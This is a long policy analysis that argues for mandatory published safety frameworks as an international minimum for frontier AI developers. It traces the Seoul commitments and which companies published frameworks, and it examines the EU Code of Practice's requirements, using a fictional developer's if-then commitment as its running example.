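# Mandatory Published Safety Frameworks as an International Minimum for Frontier AI Developers

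## What a safety framework is and how it could serve as an international minimum

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which capabilities it would treat as dangerous, how it will test its models for them, what safeguards it will apply if it finds them, and who in the company makes these decisions. Frontier models are general-purpose models near the limit of what AI can currently do. The frameworks deal mainly with rare and very large harms, such as help with biological weapons or an AI system that escapes human control. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts the contents into four parts: how the company identifies risks, how it measures them, how it reduces them, and how it ensures that it follows the framework.

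Developers began writing safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since built rules around them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts the published framework as part of an "emerging global baseline". That makes it an obvious candidate for a common international minimum. How good a candidate it is depends on what the document does, which is easiest to see in a single entry.

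### One entry, from test to decision

The usual building block is an if-then commitment. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on the idea, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place, and if Y is not ready, the developer delays. Take a company called Larkfield AI, which does not exist, and suppose its framework contains this entry:

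| Part of the entry | Larkfield's text |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model can coach a person with no laboratory training through making a biological weapon. |
| Test result | Untrained volunteers attempt harmless practice tasks, half of them with the model and half with only a search engine. The entry applies if the first half completes at least twice as many tasks. |
| Safeguard | A filter blocks such requests, and outside testers have tried for 200 hours to get round it and failed. The model's weights sit on systems that a criminal group is unlikely to break into. |
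| Decision | The head of safety decides whether the safeguard is good enough. Only the board can overrule. |
| If the safeguard is not ready | Larkfield does not release the model or train a more capable one. |

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model and undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, so a filter alone would not be enough.

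In March Larkfield tests a new model. Volunteers with the model finish 31 tasks and those without it finish 12, so the entry applies. The outside testers get past the filter on their third day, and the head of safety refuses to release the model. Larkfield's engineers rebuild the filter, the testers try for 200 hours without getting past it, and the model goes on sale in May, seven weeks late.

Practice tasks are needed because a direct test would have amateurs produce and release a weapon. The Carnegie Endowment lists simpler substitutes, from laboratory work on harmless materials to question-and-answer tests, which were the most common kind in 2024. Because the substitutes are easier than the real task, a model passes them before it becomes dangerous, which gives the developer a safety margin. Anthropic (2023), the company behind the Claude models, quantified that margin in its first framework.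 It committed to testing after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (roughly, the computing effort behind a model, adjusted for better training methods) and aimed to set the warning threshold at one-sixth of the level that worried it. A model just below the threshold could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger level.

Real results are seldom as clear as Larkfield's. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it reported that its models had come to pass most of the quick biology tests. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Another company with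 the same results could have decided that the safeguards were not required and, on its own understanding, broken no promise.

### The framework, the model report and other terms

Larkfield's entry applies to every model the company makes. The events of March belong in a separate model report, which covers one model and explains how the developer applied the framework to it. Developers already publish similar documents called "model cards" or "system cards", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as test results together with basic details of how the developer trained the model and what its limitations are. To check whether Larkfield kept its commitment, a reader needs the twofold rule from the framework and the figures of 31 and 12 from the model report. US state laws call the framework a "frontier AI framework" and the model report a "transparency report", while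 the EU's Code of Practice calls the framework a "Safety and Security Framework".

The same example illustrates most of the remaining terms. The twofold result is a risk threshold, the level at which the developer says it will act. The filter is a mitigation, and the rules about the head of safety and the board are governance procedures. Blacking out the filter's technical details before publication would be a redaction. In an external audit, an independent party checks whether the company follows its framework. The testers who attacked the filter did not perform an audit, since they tested a safeguard and nobody asked them to check whether Larkfield had counted the volunteers' tasks honestly.

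Laws also need a way to identify the companies they cover, and most use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Several US state laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations, which would take ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, about 116 days to reach. These laws reserve their main duties for a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier model developer whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

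Those laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind. The companies started with much larger harms in mind. In 2023, Anthropic wrote of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The EU's term, systemic risk, also covers harms to society such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, as CSIS notes.

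### Where the documents came from

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, crediting ARC Evals (now METR), a non-profit that tests AI models. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic placed its own models of the time at level 2. Level 3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed low-level autonomous abilities. The company promised to define level 4 before training a level 3 model, and to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval, and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" was to report any shortcomings to the board every quarter. In its announcement, Anthropic (2023) hoped for a "race to the top", in which competitors would adopt similar policies and compete on safety.

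OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December and graded models from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards on, and would develop it further only if it scored high or lower. An internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations. The chief executive or their delegate made the decision, without the group if necessary, and the board could reverse it.

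Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented a set of "Critical Capability Levels" and tests meant to give warning before a model reached one. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that Google, unlike the other two developers, had not specified which safeguards went with which level.

Within days, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. The three pioneers have since rewritten theirs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the third version of Google DeepMind's framework, to which the company added a lower tier of capabilities to track in April 2026. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy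 a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, which leaves more to judgement than the earlier required score did.

### What the law would require, and what it would leave alone

Under the proposal, every participating country would impose the same minimum duty on its large frontier developers to write a safety framework that covers certain subjects, publish it, and follow it. The law would not set the thresholds. Larkfield would have to explain how it assesses the risk that its models help someone build a weapon, but it could choose a twofold or a tenfold result as its trigger. Releasing the model in March would break the law because it would violate Larkfield's own entry, but writing a weak entry would be legal.

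An international requirement to publish safety frameworks would be a minimum, so any country could demand more. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is a separate matter. A US federal statute could adopt the same minimum and also bar states from exceeding it.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) comes close to this proposal. The company suggested a disclosure duty for the largest developers that legislators could adopt at state, federal or international level. Anthropic's draft text would require covered companies to "develop and follow" their own frameworks, with a short list of minimum contents.

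Safety frameworks leave the most important numbers to the companies, partly because nobody else has them. Alaga and colleagues observe that no universal standard exists for an acceptable level of risk, so each developer sets its own. The ambiguous biology results suggest that a regulator who wrote a number into law today would probably choose the wrong one. There is also a political reason, since CSIS found that the heaviest proposals in the US states failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

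The main objection is that a company can comply fully and still be unsafe. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026) that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. ARI proposes that the US government hold every published framework to minimum federal standards, a different and much more demanding requirement than publication. Anthropic has moved some way in this direction. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, supports the state disclosure laws but holds that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient".

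Leading companies already publish frameworks, but Anthropic argued in December 2025 that a law keeps them from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improve or competition sharpens. Such a law still lets a company lower a threshold, as long as it publishes the new version. Companies can also choose which document they use to meet the legal requirements. Anthropic uses papers that include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI (2026) likewise published a Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes and kept its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. The duty to follow a published framework may well not cover promises that appear only in a voluntary document.

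### Why states would want a floor

Governments compete for AI companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on regulating AI through the firms that rent out computing power, warns that some states may offer light regulation to attract investment, much as Ireland used low corporate taxes. A country that regulates strictly on its own may lose firms to another country, so each government has a reason to regulate less strictly than others. An agreed minimum removes the incentive to go below it, at least among the countries that join.

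Sources disagree about how strongly lighter regulation attracts AI developers. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will move AI development to places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which reports the warning, rejects its reasoning. It notes that China, the supposedly lawless rival, also regulates AI, and that Baidu's ERNIE-Bot waited roughly six months there for a mandatory security assessment. A company might well move to avoid a delay that long, but publishing its own safety plan involves no such wait. A requirement to publish a framework therefore gives firms little reason to leave and should be fairly easy for governments to agree on. However, it leaves states free to undercut one another on more burdensome rules, such as outside audits or prior approval.

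Companies face a similar pressure, and the minimum helps them less. In the 2026 revision of its framework, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company argued that some of its old commitments made sense only if competitors matched them, though it did not lower any safeguard already in place. A law that requires every developer to have thresholds but lets each choose how strict they are would not have assured Anthropic that competitors would match its commitments.

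### Five questions about any such law

Laws that all require "a safety framework" can differ a great deal in what they secure. Five questions bring out the differences.

1. Whom does the law cover? In May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25, the EU's line, and 10^26. Any such line can also miss a small model that turns out to be dangerous.

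2. What must the document contain? A law can ask for a description of the company's approach, or for named risks, stated thresholds and a matching safeguard for each. The companies' own habits differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that Meta's framework rules out release at its "high" risk level, while Microsoft's calls for further review and mitigations. Few frameworks put a number on the risk itself.

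3. Who sees it? *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes the two basic arrangements: companies that sign the EU's Code supply their frameworks to a regulator, the AI Office, and California has them publish. Where the public is the reader, the rules on redaction decide how much it learns.

4. Who checks it? The answer can be a regulator, an outside auditor or only the company. OpenAI promised independent audits in 2023, but at intervals that its own advisory group or leadership would choose.

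5. What stops the company from lowering it? Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of the published frameworks, with a language model doing the first round of coding. Of the changes to commitments that Zhu traced, 75% weakened or removed one. Readers who relied on the company's own account of a revision would have missed 64% of the material changes, or 30% if a vague mention counts as notice. EU and Californian rules already impose duties on companies that revise their frameworks, but neither makes them list each commitment they have changed, and Zhu argues that without such a list an outsider cannot audit the revision.

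## The Seoul commitments and what companies had published by the Paris summit

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the closest thing yet to a trial of an international minimum, though they are not legally binding. The British and South Korean governments announced at an AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024 that sixteen AI developers from six countries had agreed to them. Each developer promised, among other things, to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

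Three of the sixteen companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already adopted safety frameworks. The commitments drew on those frameworks, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of Britain's approach to AI regulation. The behaviour of the other thirteen is evidence of what a shared public deadline can achieve without a regulator.

### What the companies promised

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, has eight numbered paragraphs. Paragraph I asks companies to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.

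Under Paragraph II, each company sets out the threshold at which a severe risk, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". It also monitors how close its models are to that threshold, explains how it chose it, and gives specific examples of models that would pose an intolerable risk. Governments may contribute to the thresholds, but the text contains none of its own. A definition at the end adds only that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. The fictional Larkfield's twofold test result would satisfy that definition.

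Under paragraph III, a company explains how it will identify and apply mitigations, including security for the weights of unreleased models, to keep risks within its thresholds. It does not have to name the mitigations in advance.

The document's most demanding commitment is in Paragraph IV, where companies agree "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. Each company judges for itself whether that condition has been met.

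Paragraph V commits companies to continued investment in all of this. Paragraph VI, on accountability, commits them to adhere to the first five paragraphs, keep their internal governance under review, and assign people and resources to the work, all of which happens inside the company. Paragraph VIII comes closer to outside scrutiny, but it only commits companies to explain how, "if at all", governments, researchers and the public take part in assessing the risks and the company's adherence, so a company could comply by stating that they take no part.

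The transparency promise, in paragraph VII, has two exceptions. A company may withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The text leaves that judgment to the company. The company should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, such as its home government, "as appropriate".

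The preamble also weakens the commitments by allowing the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve, as long as the companies announce the changes and give reasons. Read literally, that covers even the promise to stop in paragraph IV. The definition of frontier AI covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company well behind the leaders could reply that it had no frontier model to assess. That excuse would be harder to use for the publication promise, which applies to every signatory. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of frameworks, even offers a sample framework for "pre-frontier" AI.

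The text does not specify who would collect or judge the frameworks, or what would happen to a company that did not publish one.

### Who published, and when

Four companies joined the commitments just before the deadline, bringing the total to twenty. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the pledge, records an update on 7 February 2025, the Friday before the Paris summit. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the new signatories as the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

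METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an earlier version of its index, lists the published documents and the signatories that had none. Together with other records it gives this picture:

| Signatory | Document | First published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | December 2023 |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement |
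| Magic (joined February 2025) | AGI Readiness Policy | 2024 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 2024 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Early February 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Early February 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Early February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Early February 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Early February 2025 |
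| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Draft in February 2025, final version between May and December 2025 |
| Nvidia (joined February 2025) | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 |
| IBM | Summary of its existing AI governance practices | By March 2025, but not a framework for severe risks |
| Samsung | On-device AI Safety Framework | By March 2025, but METR lists it separately |
| Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | None | Nothing by December 2025 |
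| MiniMax, 01.AI (both joined February 2025) | None | Nothing by December 2025 |

Several companies finished their frameworks just before the summit. The copy of Amazon's framework that METR links to has a file name ending in "final-2-9", which suggests that Amazon was still editing it the day before the summit. Google DeepMind published a second version of its framework the same week. The date of xAI's draft is less clear. *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) dates it to the February summit, but METR's copy is dated 20 February.

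This bunching is the best evidence that the deadline worked. Of the thirteen original signatories that had no framework when they signed, only Naver published one in 2024. Five more published in the days before the summit, and xAI produced its draft at about the same time. The EU was drafting its Code of Practice during the same months, so some of these companies may have been preparing a document anyway, but that would not explain why so many finished in the same fortnight.

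The effect was also brief. Seven of the thirteen published something, if xAI's draft counts. After Nvidia published, no other signatory did so for the rest of 2025.

It is hard to find one trait that separates the companies that published from those that did not. Nationality explains some of the difference, since none of the three Chinese signatories had published by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Two of them had joined only three days before the 10 February deadline, so missing it means little, but their failure to publish in the following nine months is more significant. Elsewhere, companies from the same country differed. In Abu Dhabi, G42 published and the Technology Innovation Institute did not. Naver and Samsung are both from South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, but only Naver wrote a framework for severe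 risks. Mistral, a French company, missed the deadline even though the summit was in Paris.

How close a company was to the frontier probably also affected whether it published a framework. Most of the companies with the strongest models did, and several of those that did not were minor competitors by 2025. But Naver and Cohere also published frameworks, though neither was a leading developer.

The deadline did not apply to companies that had not signed the commitments, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The model that attracted the most attention in the weeks before the Paris summit came from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose app had caused a sharp fall in Nvidia's share price.

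### Why the counts differ

Published counts of the frameworks range from six to twelve, mostly because they cover different sets of companies. Of the sixteen original signatories, nine had a finished framework around the time of the Paris summit, or ten with xAI's draft. Adding Magic and Nvidia, which joined later, brings the total to twelve. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gives this figure, out of twenty companies, for March 2025. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives the same figure for May.

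Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, also counted at least twelve companies with frameworks in November and wrote that the number had more than doubled during the year. This is correct, since five companies had them at the end of 2024, but it could suggest steady growth, and nearly all of the increase came in February.

Sources also differ on how many signatories published no framework. The paper on China counts eight, while METR's index lists six that published nothing. The other two, IBM and Samsung, published documents about something else. The count of six companies that "met" the commitments comes from a tracker that instead assessed whether each company had done everything it promised.

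### Publishing a framework and keeping the commitments

A company could publish on time and still leave out what the Seoul commitments called for. In a March 2025 analysis, METR checked the twelve documents for nine common components. Nine documents contained capability thresholds, which paragraph II requires in some form. Eight set conditions for halting deployment, and seven set conditions for halting development, the subject of paragraph IV. Only six companies appear in METR's lists for all three components: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

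METR's December 2025 edition found modest progress. xAI had added conditions for halting deployment and Nvidia had added conditions for halting development, but still only the same six companies had all three components. METR recorded only whether a component was present, so a vague halting condition counted as much as a precise one.

Cohere's framework shows how loosely the term "safety framework" can be applied. In Seoul, signatories committed to publishing a framework focused on severe risks. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, wrote mainly about risks to its customers, such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs. METR found no capability thresholds or halting conditions in the framework, yet every count includes Cohere among the twelve.

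xAI's draft described thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to manage risk. In the final version they became thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". The company had finished the document, but it had still not said that it would apply them.

Even the stronger frameworks included conditions that are not in paragraph IV or elsewhere in the Seoul text. Meta promised to protect a dangerous model from theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

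The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the sixteen original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker on whether they had publicly fulfilled every component of the commitments. It considered the quality of the text and, where evidence existed, the company's conduct. Ten companies fell short, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. The highest grade was a B-, which Anthropic received, and six companies got an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, summarises the tracker's results as six companies that fully met the commitments, four that partly met them and six that fell short.

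The six F grades probably belong to the six original signatories without a framework for severe risks, although the summaries do not list them. The six companies that passed cannot be the same six that had all three of METR's components, because METR's group includes Meta, which the Midas Project failed. METR and the Midas Project both read the documents carefully but disagreed about who had complied, as one would expect when the commitments leave so much "as appropriate". The Midas Project also found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, so a pass on its tracker did not mean that a company's thresholds were clear.

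SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, was harsher still. It gave none of the twelve frameworks more than 34%, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It judged them against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, a standard well above anything the companies had promised in Seoul.

Outsiders could not tell whether most companies were following their frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews* makes this point and names only Anthropic and G42 as having committed to commission outside reviews. xAI's lapses, however, were easy to see. It missed its own deadline of 10 May 2025 for its final framework, and in July it released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading developers usually publish (Fortune, 2025). Under the Seoul text, signatories had agreed to report publicly on a model's capabilities, limitations and inappropriate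 uses.

Later grades suggest that signing, publishing and performing well are only loosely connected. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for their safety frameworks. Meta and xAI received a D+. Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, received a D- and had told the institute that it was working on a plan for existential risks. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had never signed, received an F. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies across six areas of safety, gave failing overall grades only to xAI, which had signed and published a framework; Mistral, which had signed but not published one; and DeepSeek, which had done neither.

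Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. All four are among the six companies whose frameworks had met METR's test on thresholds and halting.

Anthropic's argument that some commitments made sense only if competitors matched them is especially awkward for the Seoul model. Anthropic's main American competitors had all signed paragraph IV, so on paper they had matched the commitment to stop. Anthropic evidently did not think it could rely on their signatures, which was reasonable given that the text lets companies' approaches evolve.

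AI companies also followed through unevenly on voluntary commitments they made before Seoul, according to a study that Bengio and colleagues cite. They did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights.

### What the next summits did about it

At the end of the Seoul summit, the UK government announced that states would also work on thresholds for severe risks before the meeting in France. If they had agreed on thresholds, the companies' frameworks would have had a common standard to meet.

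The Paris statement contains no such thresholds. It commends the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety, but its only reference to the Seoul pledge is "we note the voluntary commitments launched there" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). It does not mention that the deadline for the frameworks had just passed or that several companies had missed it. Most of the text is about access to AI, energy, jobs and development.

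Fifty-eight countries, including South Korea, signed the statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. Britain and the United States, the governments best placed to press the companies, did not sign even this mild statement. Britain had announced the commitments jointly with South Korea, and most of the companies that made them are based in the United States.

On 7 February, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a tool through which developers can report on their safety work, with support from several Seoul signatories. The tool follows a G7 code of conduct, however, and was not designed to check which companies had kept their Seoul commitments.

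The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, produced new voluntary commitments on other subjects. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, the first of the two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments is to generate evidence on how people use AI, to help policymakers. The second concerns testing AI systems across languages and cultural contexts. Fortune (2026) called them "safety commitments", but neither commits companies to set a risk threshold, define a halting condition or publish a framework.

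Within hours, Cyrus Hodes, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, which ran events alongside the summit, welcomed the commitments but argued that they left gaps in frontier safety, LatestLY reported. *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, pointed out that the New Delhi summit had created no means of enforcement. Brookings saw a broader shift in international attention from safety to the spread of AI, driven by countries that fear exclusion from its benefits. Those countries understandably did not prioritize overdue safety frameworks from companies like Inflection AI.

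The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names eleven participants in the New Delhi commitments, four of them Indian. The other seven had signed in Seoul and had published a framework by the Paris summit. The list includes none of the eight Seoul signatories that had not published one by then.

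## The European Union: a detailed framework given to the regulator

The Seoul text did not name anyone to receive or judge the companies' frameworks. The European Union gave both jobs to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, and describes the contents of a framework in far more detail than any summit has. The EU's binding law does not mention safety frameworks, which appear only in a code that companies may choose to sign.

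The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning risk from capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models. A developer must notify the Commission of any such model, usually identified by training compute above 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of independent experts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

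Designation brings four extra duties, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists as evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and maintaining cybersecurity. Models released since 2 August 2025 have had to comply from the start. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

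The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, turns these short duties into instructions. Independent experts prepared it as a voluntary tool, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that developers can use it to show compliance. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety chapter as ten commitments with detailed appendices. It also states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a signatory could follow it and still break the law.

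### What the framework must contain

Every signatory's framework has to deal with four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The company must also look for other systemic risks under five broad headings, including public health and fundamental rights. The examples range from major accidents to concentration of power.

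For each of the four listed risks, the company defines "systemic risk tiers". A tier must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be above the model's current level. Larkfield's twofold result is measurable and based on capability, but its new model has already reached that tier, so the company would need to define a higher one. It would also need tiers for loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation, which its single entry does not cover.

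The Code leaves the numbers to the company, as the Seoul commitments did, but requires the company to justify them. Larkfield would have to explain to the AI Office why a twofold result is the right trigger and how using it keeps the risk acceptable. It would also have to leave a safety margin in case tests underestimate the model, its capabilities later improve, or safeguards fail. A tenfold trigger would be harder to defend on those terms, though the Code does not rule it out. The Code does not define an acceptable level of risk, and a company may express its estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical".

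The framework then outlines the safeguards each tier calls for. The Code is unusually concrete about security. A company must say which attackers it intends to keep out, and these must include outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Larkfield's promise to resist "a criminal group" is vague by comparison. Oddly, the security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The rationale is that a thief would gain little, but the exception covers more models each time someone releases a stronger open model.

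The company must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, with the assumptions behind it. The Seoul text included nothing like this. The forecast may be among the most useful parts of the framework for a regulator, because it can give warning of a more dangerous model before there are test results.

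The company runs quick tests during development and a full assessment before release. The quick tests take place at trigger points, which the company can set by time, training compute, stage of development or number of users, and must justify in its framework. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it may not proceed and must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment. Larkfield only repaired and retested its filter. Under the Code, it would also have had to reconsider which risks the model posed, though it would not have had to repeat any work that was still valid.

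### Who is responsible, and when the company must look again

The framework must name who holds each of the Code's four responsibilities: overseeing the company's risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board that the process is adequate. The Code presumes that a company has complied if, among other things, executives who run research or products are also responsible for the risks they create, while a different executive monitors them. Larkfield's head of safety could fill the monitoring role if they do not also run research or product development.

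Companies evidently need help with these provisions. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), a legal study of this one commitment, still treats its interpretation as an open question. The study focuses on the four responsibilities because they most need clarification, and it offers developers a checklist.

A signatory must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It must reassess the framework every 12 months after that, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate or that it is no longer following the framework. A serious incident or near miss can be such a reason, even if it involved another company's similar model.

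The reassessment covers whether the framework still suits the models the company expects to build over the next 12 months and whether the company has followed it, including every instance of non-adherence and the reasons. That record would be very informative to an outsider, but under the Code the AI Office does not receive it automatically and would have to ask for it.

Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. This makes it harder to revise a framework quietly, though it falls short of the commitment-by-commitment list that Zhu wanted. The Code also requires the framework to remain "state-of-the-art", which its glossary defines as beyond best practice. On paper, a company that weakened its framework to match a lax competitor would break the Code even if it announced the change. Nobody has yet tested how far the AI Office would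 apply this reading.

### Outside evaluators

The Code requires a company to have a model tested before release by qualified independent evaluators as well as its own staff. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk concerned and adequate information security, and they must not depend on the company financially or operationally. The company must give them enough time and computing power, and suitable access, which can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

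A company can release a model without outside testing in two cases. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code came out. To use this exemption, the company must know the older model well, and the new one must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks. The second case is when the company searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty. Few organisations can do this work, so the second exemption could matter a good deal. In late 2026, the AI Office was still working on what qualifications and independence to require of evaluators when it presented the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose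 AI models*, a report on a workshop about the subject.

In the EU, the company itself assesses whether it has followed its framework, and outside assurance is needed only "as appropriate". Illinois, by contrast, will require annual independent audits from 2028.

### What the AI Office receives and what the public receives

The AI Office receives the whole framework and the model report. In the report, the company has to justify its decision to proceed, state the conditions under which that justification would fail, and supply all relevant test results, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. With those samples, the AI Office could begin to check whether Larkfield had counted its volunteers' tasks honestly, which nobody outside the company could do from the totals of 31 and 12.

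The public gets much less than the regulator. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken a safeguard.

| Document | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The full text without redactions, within five business days of the company's approval. The same applies to updates. | A summary, if the condition holds |
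| Model report | The full text by the day of release, with redactions only where national security law requires them. Updates follow, normally at least every six months for the company's most capable models. | A summary of the risk assessment and safeguards, if the condition holds |
| Serious incident report | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing required |
| Detailed records on architecture, tests and safeguards | Available on request | Nothing required |

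A company acting in good faith can deliver the full model report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding.

Whether the EU requires publication at all depends on how the word "necessary" is read. The more natural reading is that a company with a new, more capable model should normally publish a summary. The Code expressly exempts companies from publishing when their models are similarly safe or safer, and that exemption would be pointless if they seldom had to publish anyway. A company could still argue that publication is hardly ever necessary, because the AI Office already has the full text and can assess the risk without the public's help. The company makes the first judgment, and the Code does not name anyone to review it.

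Even on the generous reading, the duty covers only a summary and binds only companies that signed. The Act's four systemic-risk duties do not include publishing a framework. Companies therefore have a strong duty to report to a regulator but only a weak, conditional commitment to inform the public. If an international minimum required publishing a framework, the EU's present rules would not quite meet it, though they require more in nearly every other respect.

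The gap may be small in practice for OpenAI and Anthropic, which must publish their frameworks under California law anyway. It is larger for a developer that sells only in Europe.

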